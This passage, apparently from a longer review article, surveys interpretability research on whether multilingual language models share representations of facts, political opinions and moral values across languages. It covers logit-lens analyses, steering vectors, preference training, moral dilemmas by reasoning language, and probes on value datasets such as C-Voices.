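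Verma and colleagues caution that their results do not rule out shared representations, since the layer that an edit changes may not be where the model retrieves the fact. Studies using other methods have found sharing. In *Qualifying Knowledge and Knowledge Sharing in Multilingual Models* (2025), Guerin and colleagues looked for the neurons most closely tied to particular facts and found some overlap across as many as ten languages. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) removed information from a model instead of adding it. Removing what the languages had in common made the model forget facts in all of them, while removing what was specific to one language mainly affected that language.

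Whether an edit carries over from one language to another also depends on the editing method. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits made with a method designed for several languages can carry over to languages in which the edit wasn't made. An edit that doesn't carry over is therefore weaker evidence than one that does, because the method may not have changed what the two languages share.

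### Right in the middle layers, wrong at the end

A model can also share a representation between languages and still give inconsistent answers. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, asked Llama 2 7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The logit lens showed "Ottawa" in English in the middle layers, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese.

They used 2,619 facts to look for the same pattern in Llama 2 in 12 languages and in a small version of BLOOM in seven. In Llama 2, the computation seemed to go through three stages:

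1. From about layer 9, the hidden states reflected what kind of fact the question was about, such as a capital city.
2. From about layer 12, they also reflected the particular answer. The hidden states for the same question in different languages remained similar.
3. From about layer 28, they diverged as the model switched to the language of the answer.

Even when the final answer was wrong, the right one had usually risen towards the top of the ranking in the middle layers. The wrong answer overtook it only as the model switched languages. Ai and colleagues found a similar drop in consistency in the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

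If the last layers cause the errors, skipping them should help. Wang and colleagues fitted a linear function for each language that goes from a late hidden state h_n directly to the final one, h_N:

h_N ≈ Wh_n + b

They learned W and b from questions the model already answered correctly, 25 for each type of fact. The shortcut raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. It also made the answers more consistent across languages.

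The shortcut removed only about 15% of the errors in each model, so most of the errors must have other causes or need a better repair. The right answer was also rarely available as a complete word. In Llama 2, translating the top tokens from the layer where the shortcut begins gave the correct answer only about 14% of the time. Some of those tokens were probably word fragments or already in the language of the answer.

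### Facts that the model fails to combine

Some questions require two facts. To name the capital of tennis player Rod Laver's country, a model has to work out that Laver is Australian and then that Australia's capital is Canberra. A model may answer such a question correctly in English but not in Korean, even if it can answer each part separately in Korean.

In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) trace these failures to attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. They report that the same neurons store the facts for all the languages, but that in languages with less training text the heads fail to pass information to the right neurons. Retraining only those heads substantially improved the answers.

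In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of question in much larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. For each language, they kept only questions whose two parts the model could answer separately in that language. They also dropped questions it could answer from a shortened version without combining the facts. Llama still answered only about a third of the remaining questions correctly in each language.

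The researchers identified 70 of Llama's 5,120 attention heads, and 42 of Qwen's, that helped to carry the intermediate answer, such as "Australia", in all five languages. They then doubled these heads' output on questions that the model had answered correctly in English but not in another language. Llama then answered 37% to 52% of these questions correctly, depending on the language, and Qwen 12% to 35%. Doubling the output of the same number of randomly chosen heads corrected about 10% for Llama and 5% for Qwen. In many of these cases, the model had the two facts it needed and a shared mechanism for combining them, but had still given inconsistent answers.

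The cause of those failures is unclear. The output of the shared heads was about as strong when the model failed as when it succeeded, so the signal may be going in the wrong direction rather than being too weak.

The study also found heads that mattered for particular languages. In Llama, any two of the sets for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish had, on average, less than 2% of their combined heads in common. This is partly because the researchers excluded the heads that mattered in every language before they looked for language-specific ones. But switching off a language's own heads made correct answers in that language less likely. Even when the models answer consistently, they seem to use a mixture of shared and separate parts.

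### The same solutions, different features

How much of its representation a model shares across languages can also vary greatly, even when its answers agree completely. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, gave five small models 250 school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, so its final answers were perfectly consistent.

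They then used sparse autoencoders to break the hidden states into features, with 128 active at a time, and counted how many of the 128 were active in both of two languages:

| Model | Problems solved in all six languages | Active features in common, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 137 | 87–96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 151 | 11–62% |
| Qwen3 4B | 202 | 13–51% |
| Phi-3 mini | 63 | 1–17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 4–6% |

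Llama reached the same answers in all six languages while using hardly any of the same features across them. The measured overlap may be low partly because the researchers compared tokens at equal distances from the end of each solution, where a Chinese solution may be at a different step from an English one.

Gemma's high figure does not show that it reasons the same way in every language, either. About 90% of its active features were the same even when the two problems differed, so many of them probably have little to do with any particular problem.

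To test whether shared features have the same function in both languages, Bogdanov and Huang took the features active in both and replaced their values in one language with those from the other. If the features were interchangeable, this should have made little difference. In Gemma, the replacement changed the model's next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. Gemma had far more features to replace than the other models, which partly explains the size of the effect.

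The researchers also trained autoencoders to produce similar features for the same problem in every language. This raised the measured similarity at nearly every layer, but replacing a feature became less disruptive at only 39 of the 78 layers they tested. The most consistently shared features often marked the end of a sentence or a phrase that introduces the answer. Two solutions can share these features without following the same reasoning.

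### Does more sharing make answers more consistent?

A model can have a shared representation without giving consistent answers, or the reverse. Researchers have tried to find out how much one affects the other by making a model's representations more alike across languages.

Before steering the models, Lim and colleagues used the logit lens to see whether the middle layers of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models favoured answers in English or in the language of the question. The smaller models mostly favoured English, while the largest, with 27 and 32 billion parameters, shifted towards the language of the question. This may be why the larger models were more accurate but gained little in consistency. In most of the models, languages whose hidden states were furthest from English also tended to have less accurate and less consistent answers.

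That correlation could simply reflect training data, since a language with little training text might both stray from English and get worse answers. The researchers therefore computed a steering vector for each language m from 50 questions and their English versions:

v = average of h(question in English) − h(question in m)

Adding this vector in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model made its answers more accurate and more consistent with the English ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effect, so the shared space contributes to consistency in this model. This steering was less effective in the larger models. In Qwen 2.5 32B, it could make the answers more consistent but less accurate. A model that has learned a fact separately in Japanese may lose that knowledge when steering pushes it towards English.

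Another approach is to build a shared representation into the model's input. *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found that models gave conflicting answers across six languages in 17.3% to 57.5% of cases. Representing each token as a combination of its equivalents in several languages reduced the conflicts by at most 4.7%.

Verma and colleagues tried to bring languages together before editing. An edit in English changes a layer's output by some vector r₁ when the model reads the English name of, say, a person. When the model reads the same name in Hindi, the output changes by αr₁, where α measures how much of the edit gets through. If the Hindi answer requires a change of r₂, the edit misses by

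r₂ − αr₁

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to produce similar hidden states for the same fact in different languages, which raised α sharply. The table shows the results for one editing method:

| Language | α before | α after | New answer preferred before | New answer preferred after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 | 0.86 | 73% | 61% |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.62 | 50% | 50% |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.52 | 47% | 59% |
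| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.58 | 34% | 40% |

Much more of each edit now reached the other languages, but the answers improved only in Urdu and Chinese, and got worse in German. This was because r₂ pointed in a largely different direction from r₁, so even a strong English edit pushed the model in the wrong direction. The extra training also lowered accuracy on a separate language task by 4 to 8 points.

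These results fit Ai and colleagues' suggestion that similar representations may be necessary but not sufficient for consistency. However, the results for BLOOM in Bengali and Llama 3.2 in mathematics suggest that similar representations may not always be necessary, at least when a model can learn the right answer separately in each language.

### From facts to values

As Ifergan and colleagues point out, whether a fact is true hardly depends on the language. Value judgments have no agreed set of correct answers, so errors are harder to identify. Suppose someone asked a model about euthanasia in Arabic, and the logit lens showed "justified" in the middle layers, but the model answered "unjustified". The model might have failed to carry its answer over into Arabic, as it did with "Ottawa". But it might also have drawn on what it had learned from Arabic texts, or post-training might have changed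 how it answers such questions. The fact that "justified" appeared first would not be a reason to treat it as the model's view over the final answer.

A political stance also has no single stored answer that researchers could edit. A model's support for an inheritance tax may depend on what it associates with fairness, families and the economy, and on how the question is worded. English and Hindi may share some of these associations but not others. The 8.4% figure for BLOOM therefore does not indicate how much of a political stance two languages share.

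In the experiment by Weeber and colleagues, political opinions spread from English to languages that all use the Latin alphabet. Edits to facts also spread most easily between languages that use this alphabet. A harder test would be to repeat the experiment with Hindi, Arabic and Chinese, which would show whether opinions cross scripts more easily than facts do.

Steering a model towards English makes sense for factual questions if the model answers them correctly more often in English. On a moral question, the same steering could make the model's answers agree by replacing its Hindi answer with its English one. Lim and colleagues warn that using English-centred methods beyond reasoning tasks might reinforce cultural biases.

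## Do English training and English reasoning make answers alike?

A model's answers could be alike across languages because it learned its opinions mainly from English text and applies them in every language, or because it reasons in English whatever the language of the question. Researchers have tested the first explanation by training models on English material only, and the second by telling models which language to reason in.

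### Political opinions in five languages

Weeber and colleagues first checked whether models had stable political opinions. They gave 15 models 239 statements from European voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties. Each model had to agree or disagree with several wordings of each statement in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Only six models, ranging from Phi-3.5, with about 3 billion parameters, to GPT-3.5, gave answers stable enough to analyse further.

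The overall left–right position of these models did not differ significantly between English and any other language. Answers did differ on some individual issues. For example, answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more than answers in English did. But the models did not reproduce the differences that opinion surveys find between European countries.

### Training on English manifestos

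The researchers then trained Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation, a method that developers also use in post-training. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it. As before, σ gives a number between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. The loss falls when training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

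The researchers prompted models to agree or disagree with 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from party manifestos written in English. To move a model to the left, they marked "agree" as the preferred answer for left-wing statements and "disagree" for right-wing ones. To move it to the right, they did the reverse. A model therefore could not succeed just by agreeing more often.

Both models' answers shifted in all five languages. After training, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages. Llama showed one, on the welfare state, after right-wing training.

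The new opinions carried over less fully to other tasks. When the models wrote opinionated summaries on subjects such as privatisation, nearly all of them leaned left, though those with right-wing training did so the least. The training had used the same agree-or-disagree format as the main test, so some of what the models learned may apply only to questionnaires.

The experiment also does not show how the opinions spread. Weeber and colleagues suggest that English may act as a dominant "first language", or that training in any language may affect all the others equally. The experiment did not cover distant languages either. The researchers expect languages with little training text to follow English closely, but edits to single facts suggest otherwise, since almost none of BLOOM's English edits carried over to Bengali. Opinions may spread more easily than facts because thousands of examples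 with the same political slant can teach a model a general leaning, while an edit changes only one fact.

### Other traits, and other sources

Two earlier experiments, which Weeber and colleagues cite, included languages from outside Western Europe. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) used English data to make models less biased and less toxic. Preference optimisation significantly reduced bias in other languages too, with no systematic difference between Western and non-Western languages.

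Choenni and colleagues (2024) trained versions of an older model, mT5, on text in Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian, and tested their cultural values in 12 languages. The language of the training text had little effect, but how the values changed depended on the test language. Training on several languages at once best preserved the differences between cultures. Training therefore doesn't always cause a uniform shift like the one in political opinions.

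A common leaning may also have sources other than English. Weeber and colleagues cite a study by Naous and colleagues (2024) that found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic, perhaps because pretraining texts have a Western slant in every language. Arabic and English answers could then agree because the training texts in both languages share that slant, without any transfer between the languages.

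The political experiment didn't reward the models for keeping their old opinions in German while they learned new ones in English, so the results show what happens by default. A model might still be able to learn opposite opinions in two languages. Researchers could test this by training one model both towards the left in English and towards the right in German. If it learned both, and activation patching showed that it encoded taxation the same way in both languages, that would be direct evidence that one shared concept can support opposing stances. Hu and colleagues have already used this kind of training to make factual answers differ between Chinese and English.

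### Separating the question from the reasoning

English can also influence an answer while the model is producing it, through the model's hidden states or its written reasoning. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) reports that copying hidden states from an English run into the middle layers of a run in another language can correct the model's answer. Written reasoning is easier to control than hidden states, and Piper was referring to it when suggesting that models answer alike because they think in English and then translate.

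In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the language of a moral dilemma separately from the language the model reasoned in. They used 847 English posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas rewritten in the same form. Language models translated each set into the other language. Nine models judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly, in all four combinations of dilemma language and reasoning language. The prompt set the reasoning language by telling the model that it was a native English or Chinese speaker who thinks only in that language.

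In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. Whichever language the dilemma was written in, a model condemned the parents when it reasoned in English, stressing the unfair balance of power, and supported them when it reasoned in Chinese, stressing loyalty to the family line.

Most cases were less clear-cut. The table shows the average change across the nine models when the researchers varied only one of the two languages. The averages for individual verdicts come from the study's figures for each model.

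| | Dilemma language changed | Reasoning language changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of narrators judged wrong** | | |
| Reddit dilemmas | 3.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Chinese dilemmas | 3.3 points | 6.9 points |
| **Individual verdicts that changed** | | |
| Reddit dilemmas | 18.3% | 17.8% |
| Chinese dilemmas | 16.1% | 13.1% |

The reasoning language had about twice the effect on the overall share, but it did not change more individual verdicts. This can happen because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 18 of 100 verdicts change, the share moves by 2 points when 10 become more lenient and 8 harsher, but by 8 points when 13 become more lenient and 5 harsher. On the Reddit dilemmas, 68% of the verdicts that changed with the reasoning language were more lenient in Chinese.

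The factor of two is also only approximate. The shares listed for each model give averages of about 7.2 and 11.3 points for the Reddit dilemmas, and 2.0 and 6.2 for the Chinese ones. These don't match the averages that Li and colleagues report, but the reasoning language still has the larger effect in both sets. It also had the larger effect when the researchers translated the Reddit posts with Google Translate instead of a language model. The models varied widely, with shifts of less than 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and more than 20 for Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu.

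### Would reasoning in English make the answers match?

If Piper's suggestion explained most of the agreement between languages, verdicts should agree much less when models reason about each version of a dilemma in its own language. When models reasoned this way, the English and Chinese versions of the Reddit dilemmas received different verdicts about 21% of the time, compared with about 18% when models reasoned about both versions in the same language. For the Chinese dilemmas, the rates were about 18% and 16%. Sharing a reasoning language therefore made the verdicts only slightly more alike.

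The verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas matched about 79% of the time even when the models reasoned in different languages. Given how often the models judged narrators to be wrong, the verdicts would match about 54% of the time by chance. Most of the agreement above chance must therefore come from something other than written English reasoning, such as common training or similar encodings. These figures cover only English and Chinese, and only right-or-wrong verdicts.

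It is also unclear whether the reasoning language caused the changes. When told to reason in English about a Chinese text, Ernie often did not, and on the Chinese dilemmas it never did. Yet it judged the narrator to be in the wrong in 43.6% of those dilemmas when told to think as an English speaker, and in 31.5% when told to think as a Chinese speaker. The language of its written reasoning cannot explain that gap, but the role it was given might. Among the six models that nearly always followed the instruction, the reasoning language had 1.5 times the effect of the dilemma language.

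To test the influence of the role, Li and colleagues asked three models to answer 30 dilemmas in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would apply in English. This reduced the number of changed verdicts by 12% to 33%, depending on the model, so the role may be only part of the explanation. The models also wrote about a quarter as many characters when reasoning in Chinese as in English. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, but the models may also have considered the dilemmas less thoroughly.

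### Harsher verdicts or different values?

A model could judge more people to be wrong in English because it has different priorities, or because it applies the same priorities more strictly. To find out, Li and colleagues used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into types such as care, loyalty and purity. Five language models scored how far each narrator was guided by each concern. The researchers then fitted this equation to each model's verdicts in each combination of languages:

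log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + Σ β_d M_d

P is the probability that the model judges the narrator wrong, and M_d is the score for concern d. β_d measures how concern d affects the verdict, and β₀ is the model's baseline severity.

Severity changed with the reasoning language, but the ranking of the seven concerns by weight stayed nearly the same. The average Spearman correlation was 0.88, roughly what three swaps between neighbours on the list would produce. Li and colleagues call this "calibration drift, not value drift" and conclude that the models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese.

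This is plausible for the average verdict, but individual cases such as the paternity test look more like a change of priorities. The conclusion also depends on the scores. Two of the researchers scored 40 mostly difficult cases themselves, and their scores correlated with the language models' scores at 0.65 for care, but only 0.28 for loyalty and −0.27 for equality, the two concerns on which the paternity verdict depended.

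### People who answer in a foreign language

People's moral judgments can also change with the language. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, asked 725 native speakers of English or Spanish about the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a heavy man in front of a train would save five people. They assigned some of the participants to their native language and the others to the foreign one. The share who would push him was:

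| | In English | In Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 18% | 40% |
| Native Spanish speakers | 47% | 19% |

Each group was more willing to push the man in its foreign language. If Spanish had made people think of a culture that puts the group before the individual, both groups should have been more willing in Spanish. Random answers don't explain this well either. In a second dilemma, people could save the five by diverting the train towards one person, and about 80% chose to do so in either language. Random answers in the foreign language would have pulled that figure towards 50%.

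Costa and colleagues think using a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing someone. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) found that emotions were weaker in a foreign language, but that this did not account for the change in judgments. Geipel and colleagues suggest instead that moral and social norms come to mind less readily in a foreign language.

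Later research found a smaller and less reliable effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 19 papers with 9,672 participants and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations, rising to 0.32 for dilemmas in which someone has to harm another person directly. *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) found no effect in two experiments with German speakers, although the first had only 64 participants.

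Fluency seems to matter too. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024), a review of 57 experiments, found the effect in nearly 85% of the experiments on direct harm whose participants had intermediate language skills, but no consistent pattern among highly proficient speakers. *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023) found no effect in 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish from an early age.

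Where the effect does occur, people probably keep the same values when they switch to a language they learned at school, while the language changes how strongly they react or which norms come to mind. A model's answers could likewise change with the reasoning language without any change in its values.

The comparison with models has limits. Zhu and colleagues found no reliable effect for everyday moral stories, the human test closest to Li and colleagues' dilemmas. The human effect also depends on whether a language is foreign to the speaker, and it is unclear which languages would be foreign to a model that learned dozens at once. Li and colleagues tested only English and Chinese, so they could not tell whether reasoning in Arabic or Hindi would also make the verdicts more lenient.

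### Does a stance from one source count as a shared value?

Suppose a model supports an inheritance tax in every language, but only because of the English texts it learned from. We can reasonably call that support one of the model's values. A woman whose parents taught her in Tamil that lying is wrong can be honest in English without learning it again. On this view, where a stance came from matters less than whether the model applies it consistently, in advice and essays as well as in questionnaires.

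Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who buys several copies of the same morning newspaper to make sure that its report is true. If a model's answers in 50 languages all come from English texts, they are like those copies. Their agreement is no evidence that the stance they share is correct, or that people who speak the other 49 languages accept it.

But the model itself could still favour the same things in every language even if its answers share a single source. Whether it does depends partly on how English affects the answers. A stance that spread across languages during training can influence a Tamil answer even when the model doesn't reason in English first. If the answers agree only because the model writes its reasoning in English, a user could end the agreement by asking it to reason in Tamil.

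## Do probes find shared values or only shared concepts of value?

A model can refuse a political question or answer it neutrally, so researchers have also looked for values in its hidden states. Their results depend on what the probe has learned to detect.

Suppose a hidden state had three coordinates instead of thousands. The first shows how strongly a text is about inheritance tax. The second is +1 if the text supports the tax and −1 if it opposes it. The third is 0 for English and 1 for Hindi. Just before the model answers a question about the tax, its hidden states are:

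| Language of the question | Topic | Stance | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | +1 | 0 |
| Hindi | 3 | −1 | 1 |

Researchers often compare hidden states by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Here it is

(3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) + 0 × 1) / (√10 × √11) ≈ 0.76

The two hidden states look similar, and a topic probe gives a reading of 3 for both, yet the model is about to support the tax in English and oppose it in Hindi. If it were about to support the tax in both languages, the similarity would be 0.95. With a topic coordinate of 6 instead of 3, the similarity would be 0.93 for opposite stances and 0.99 for the same stance, so a strong topic signal can make disagreement hard to detect from similarity alone.

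Many studies find a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for one set of texts from the average for another. For English texts about the tax, half in favour and half against, the average is (3, 0, 0). Subtracting the average for texts about football, (0, 0, 0), leaves (3, 0, 0), the direction of the topic. Subtracting the average for texts against the tax from the average for texts in favour gives (3, +1, 0) − (3, −1, 0) = (0, 2, 0), the direction of the stance. A study of values can therefore find either direction, depending on how its two sets of texts differ. In real models the two directions may overlap, which makes them harder to separate.

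### Seven values in sixteen languages

The first study to look for concepts of value in hidden states across many languages came from Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*. It covered fairness, truthfulness, toxicity, harmfulness, everyday morality, duty-based ethics and utilitarianism. The researchers took pairs of English texts from existing datasets, one on each side of a concept, and translated them into 15 other languages with Google Translate. They then calculated a direction for each concept c in each language:

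v_c = (1/N) Σ (r_i⁺ − r_i⁻)

Here r_i⁺ and r_i⁻ are the hidden states at the last token of the positive and negative texts in pair i, and N is the number of pairs. A direction classifies a new pair correctly if the positive text's hidden state lies further along it than the negative text's, so random guessing would be right half the time.

The nine models came from the Llama 2, Qwen and BLOOMZ families. Even the smallest were right more than 65% of the time in every language known to be in their training text, and the largest BLOOMZ model exceeded 81% in ten of its 12 languages. These figures come from each model's best layer, which inflates them somewhat.

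How similar the directions were across languages depended on the training text. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which learned mostly from English, the directions for other languages resembled each other more than they resembled the English ones. In BLOOMZ, the outliers were the four languages with the least text: Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa. But Tamil and Telugu, which are from the same language family, had directions very similar to each other. In Llama 2 and Qwen, a direction from a dominant language often worked in another language at least as well as that language's own direction. The reverse was less common.

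These results show that the models can tell fair from unfair text, or toxic from harmless text, in many languages. They do not show which text a model prefers. A censor and a writer of obscene novels can both recognise obscenity but disagree about whether it is acceptable. Xu and colleagues also found that an English direction for harmfulness could change how often Llama 2 refused requests in 11 other languages, so at least one of the directions influenced behaviour.

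Some of the directions may mix a value with a topic. One pair for harmfulness contrasts a request for help making breakfast with one for help making a bomb, and these differ in subject as well as in harm. All the pairs are translated from English and keep the labels of the English originals, so the study could not detect whether a model treats different things as fair in Korean than in English. The researchers deliberately left such cultural differences for later work.

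### From abstract statements to decisions

A model might recognise a value in a definition but fail to connect it with anything people do. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BACH-V* with ten values, including patriotism, equality, courage and curiosity, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about each value and 400 unrelated ones. It then rated every word in short explanations of these sentences from 0 to 6 for how much it brought the value to mind, and the researchers trained probes on the rated explanations.

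They then applied the probes to stories that illustrate a value without necessarily naming it. In one story about curiosity, children find a diary hidden in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. In all six models, the probes responded more strongly to stories about their own value than to stories about other values. The probes did the same with written reasoning about decisions. The models therefore seem to connect the abstract idea of a value with concrete examples of it.

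The labels, however, measured how relevant a word was to the value. An essay condemning patriotism is as relevant to patriotism as one praising it, and could receive equally high ratings. These probes therefore measure the equivalent of the topic coordinate in the invented example.

Zhang and colleagues also steered the models along the probes' directions, using English texts. Adding a direction made a model more likely to judge that an event involved the value and to choose the action that fitted it. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. The direction may encode support for the value as well as its relevance. Alternatively, steering may work like a reminder, much as someone who has just been thinking about equality might split a bill differently without having changed their values.

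Steering did not change the models' judgments about abstract statements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors inside the model. A simpler explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that steering had little room to change the answers because the models were already nearly certain whether each abstract statement was relevant. The researchers had removed such clear-cut cases from the tests with events and decisions.

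### C-Voices

The largest of these studies by number of test items starts from values that a government promotes. In September 2026, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages*, released C-Voices, a set of dilemmas about twelve "Chinese Social Values". These match the Chinese Communist Party's list of core socialist values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. The researchers built the set in four steps:

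1. They drew 200 topics for each value from reports in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper.
2. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote dilemmas on these topics in Chinese, each with one option that upholds the value and one that sacrifices it.
3. Two reviewers read all 19,200 dilemmas and kept the 14,400 that both approved.
4. They had these translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic, with one reviewer checking each language. This made 86,400 items in total.

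For each value k and layer i, the researchers calculated

v_i^k = (μ_i^{k+} − μ_i^{k−}) / ‖μ_i^{k+} − μ_i^{k−}‖

where μ_i^{k+} is the average hidden state for options that uphold the value and μ_i^{k−} the average for options that sacrifice it. Dividing by the length of the difference gives every vector a length of 1. On dilemmas the researchers had set aside for testing, these directions told the two kinds of option apart 84% of the time on average, and between 75% and 92% for individual values.

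To steer a model, they added the vector at the half of the layers where the two averages were furthest apart. They did this only when the hidden state already pointed slightly in the vector's direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.1, so that steering would not affect unrelated questions. The model then rated how closely the option that upholds the value resembled its own choice, from 0 to 4. The table shows the average ratings before and after steering, apparently rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

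| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0 → 94.6 | 93.7 → 96.9 | 90.2 → 96.1 | 89.6 → 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.0 → 91.5 | 89.0 → 90.8 | 91.8 → 92.1 | 87.3 → 87.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 → 92.0 | 88.5 → 92.6 | 87.0 → 92.5 | 81.7 → 99.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 → 83.4 | 88.1 → 91.6 | 79.6 → 89.8 | 91.4 → 93.2 |

Every rating rose, by 5.9 points on average. In a separate test, vectors calculated only from the Chinese dilemmas raised the ratings in five other languages. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the languages partly share their representations of values. Steering barely affected general knowledge. Qwen3 8B's scores on three groups of exam questions changed by less than half a point.

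The ratings before steering are better evidence of what the models favour than the vectors are. They were high in most languages, though not in Chinese for Mistral. But the prompt in this test showed only the option that upholds the value, so a general tendency to give high ratings would look the same as support for the value. When the prompt showed both options, Qwen3 8B gave the one that upholds the value an average probability of only about 62%. This average was almost identical in all four languages, and steering raised it by 5.6 to 9.3 points. The option that upholds the value was always labelled A, so a bias towards one letter could also have affected these figures.

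### Chinese values or unselfishness?

The rejected option in C-Voices usually favours short-term or personal gain. A dilemma may set justice against nepotism, dedication against laziness in government, or democracy against the abuse of power. People who reject the party's whole outlook could still choose the approved option in all three. The vector may therefore track something like selfishness, or whatever most people disapprove of, instead of a specifically Chinese value. That would also explain why it works in other languages.

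Another of the study's results fits this explanation. On 371 items from FLAMES, a Chinese safety test, steering made the models' written answers less harmful in all four categories tested, with the largest gain in legality. Steering along a general direction for respectable behaviour would probably have the same effect.

Selfishness cannot explain all the results, because some dilemmas set the value against something other than selfishness. The alternatives to freedom include over-regulation and extreme collectivism, and one alternative to the rule of law is innovation. In one dilemma about freedom, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to build resorts that would bring in money but damage wildlife habitats. The approved option is to build them, on the grounds that local governments should be free to choose their own path. Mistral rated this option 0 in Chinese, 2 in English,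 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Its Chinese response gave priority to protecting nature. Someone who cares deeply about individual liberty could give the same answer, so a low rating here is weak evidence of how much the model values freedom.

Harder dilemmas would help to distinguish between the explanations. An example is whether a villager should publicly accuse a popular official of wasting money, which sets harmony against free speech. Neither choice is selfish, and the party and its liberal critics might well choose differently. Researchers could also compare the twelve vectors. If the vector for patriotism were nearly identical to the one for integrity, both would probably represent something more general.

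### A direction is not a side

Even a vector that tracked a specifically Chinese value would not show that a model holds that value. In the invented example, adding the stance direction (0, 1, 0) twice moves the Hindi hidden state from −1 to +1, so the model supports the tax, and subtracting it twice moves the English one from +1 to −1, so the model opposes it. The direction is the same in both languages, even though the model starts out opposing the tax in Hindi and supporting it in English.

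This argument assumes that a model's direction for a value can move its answers towards or away from that value in every language. The evidence so far is partial. Zhang and colleagues steered in both directions, but only in English. The C-Voices study used several languages but steered only towards the approved values. Nguyen and colleagues found a negation direction that worked both ways in four languages, but negation concerns grammar and meaning, not values.

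A better test is whether one model has working directions for values that conflict. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2026, first released in 2025), Han, Lim and colleagues looked for the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as benevolence and achievement, on opposite sides.

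The researchers collected a model's answers to 26,334 real user questions related to these values. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into those that expressed a given value and those that did not, and the difference between the average hidden states gave a vector for that value. They did this once with the model's ordinary answers, which they call intrinsic, and once after instructing the model to prioritise the value, which they call prompted. They then added the English vectors to Qwen2.5 7B while it filled in Schwartz's questionnaire in five languages. The table shows the average change on its six-point scale:

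| Source of the vectors | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 |
| Answers with instructions | +2.44 | +1.49 | +2.71 | +2.46 | +1.95 |

The vectors also worked when the model answered in its own words, with gains of 0.8 to 1.3 points on a ten-point scale when averaged over the ten values, though steering worked better for some values than for others. In a separate test, the vector for power made the model seek power more often, while the vector for benevolence made it do so less. The same model can therefore be steered towards either of two rival values, and English vectors can strengthen values in other languages. People hold all ten of Schwartz's values to some degree, so a model can have a direction for each without contradiction. But people differ in which values they put first, and the existence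 of the directions does not show how the model ranks them.

The intrinsic vectors aren't enough to show what the model favours, even though they come from answers it gave without instructions. The calculation compares two averages, and it can give the same vector whether the model expressed the value in 90% of its answers or in 10%. That percentage would be evidence of what the model favours, and researchers would need it for similar questions in each language to compare them.

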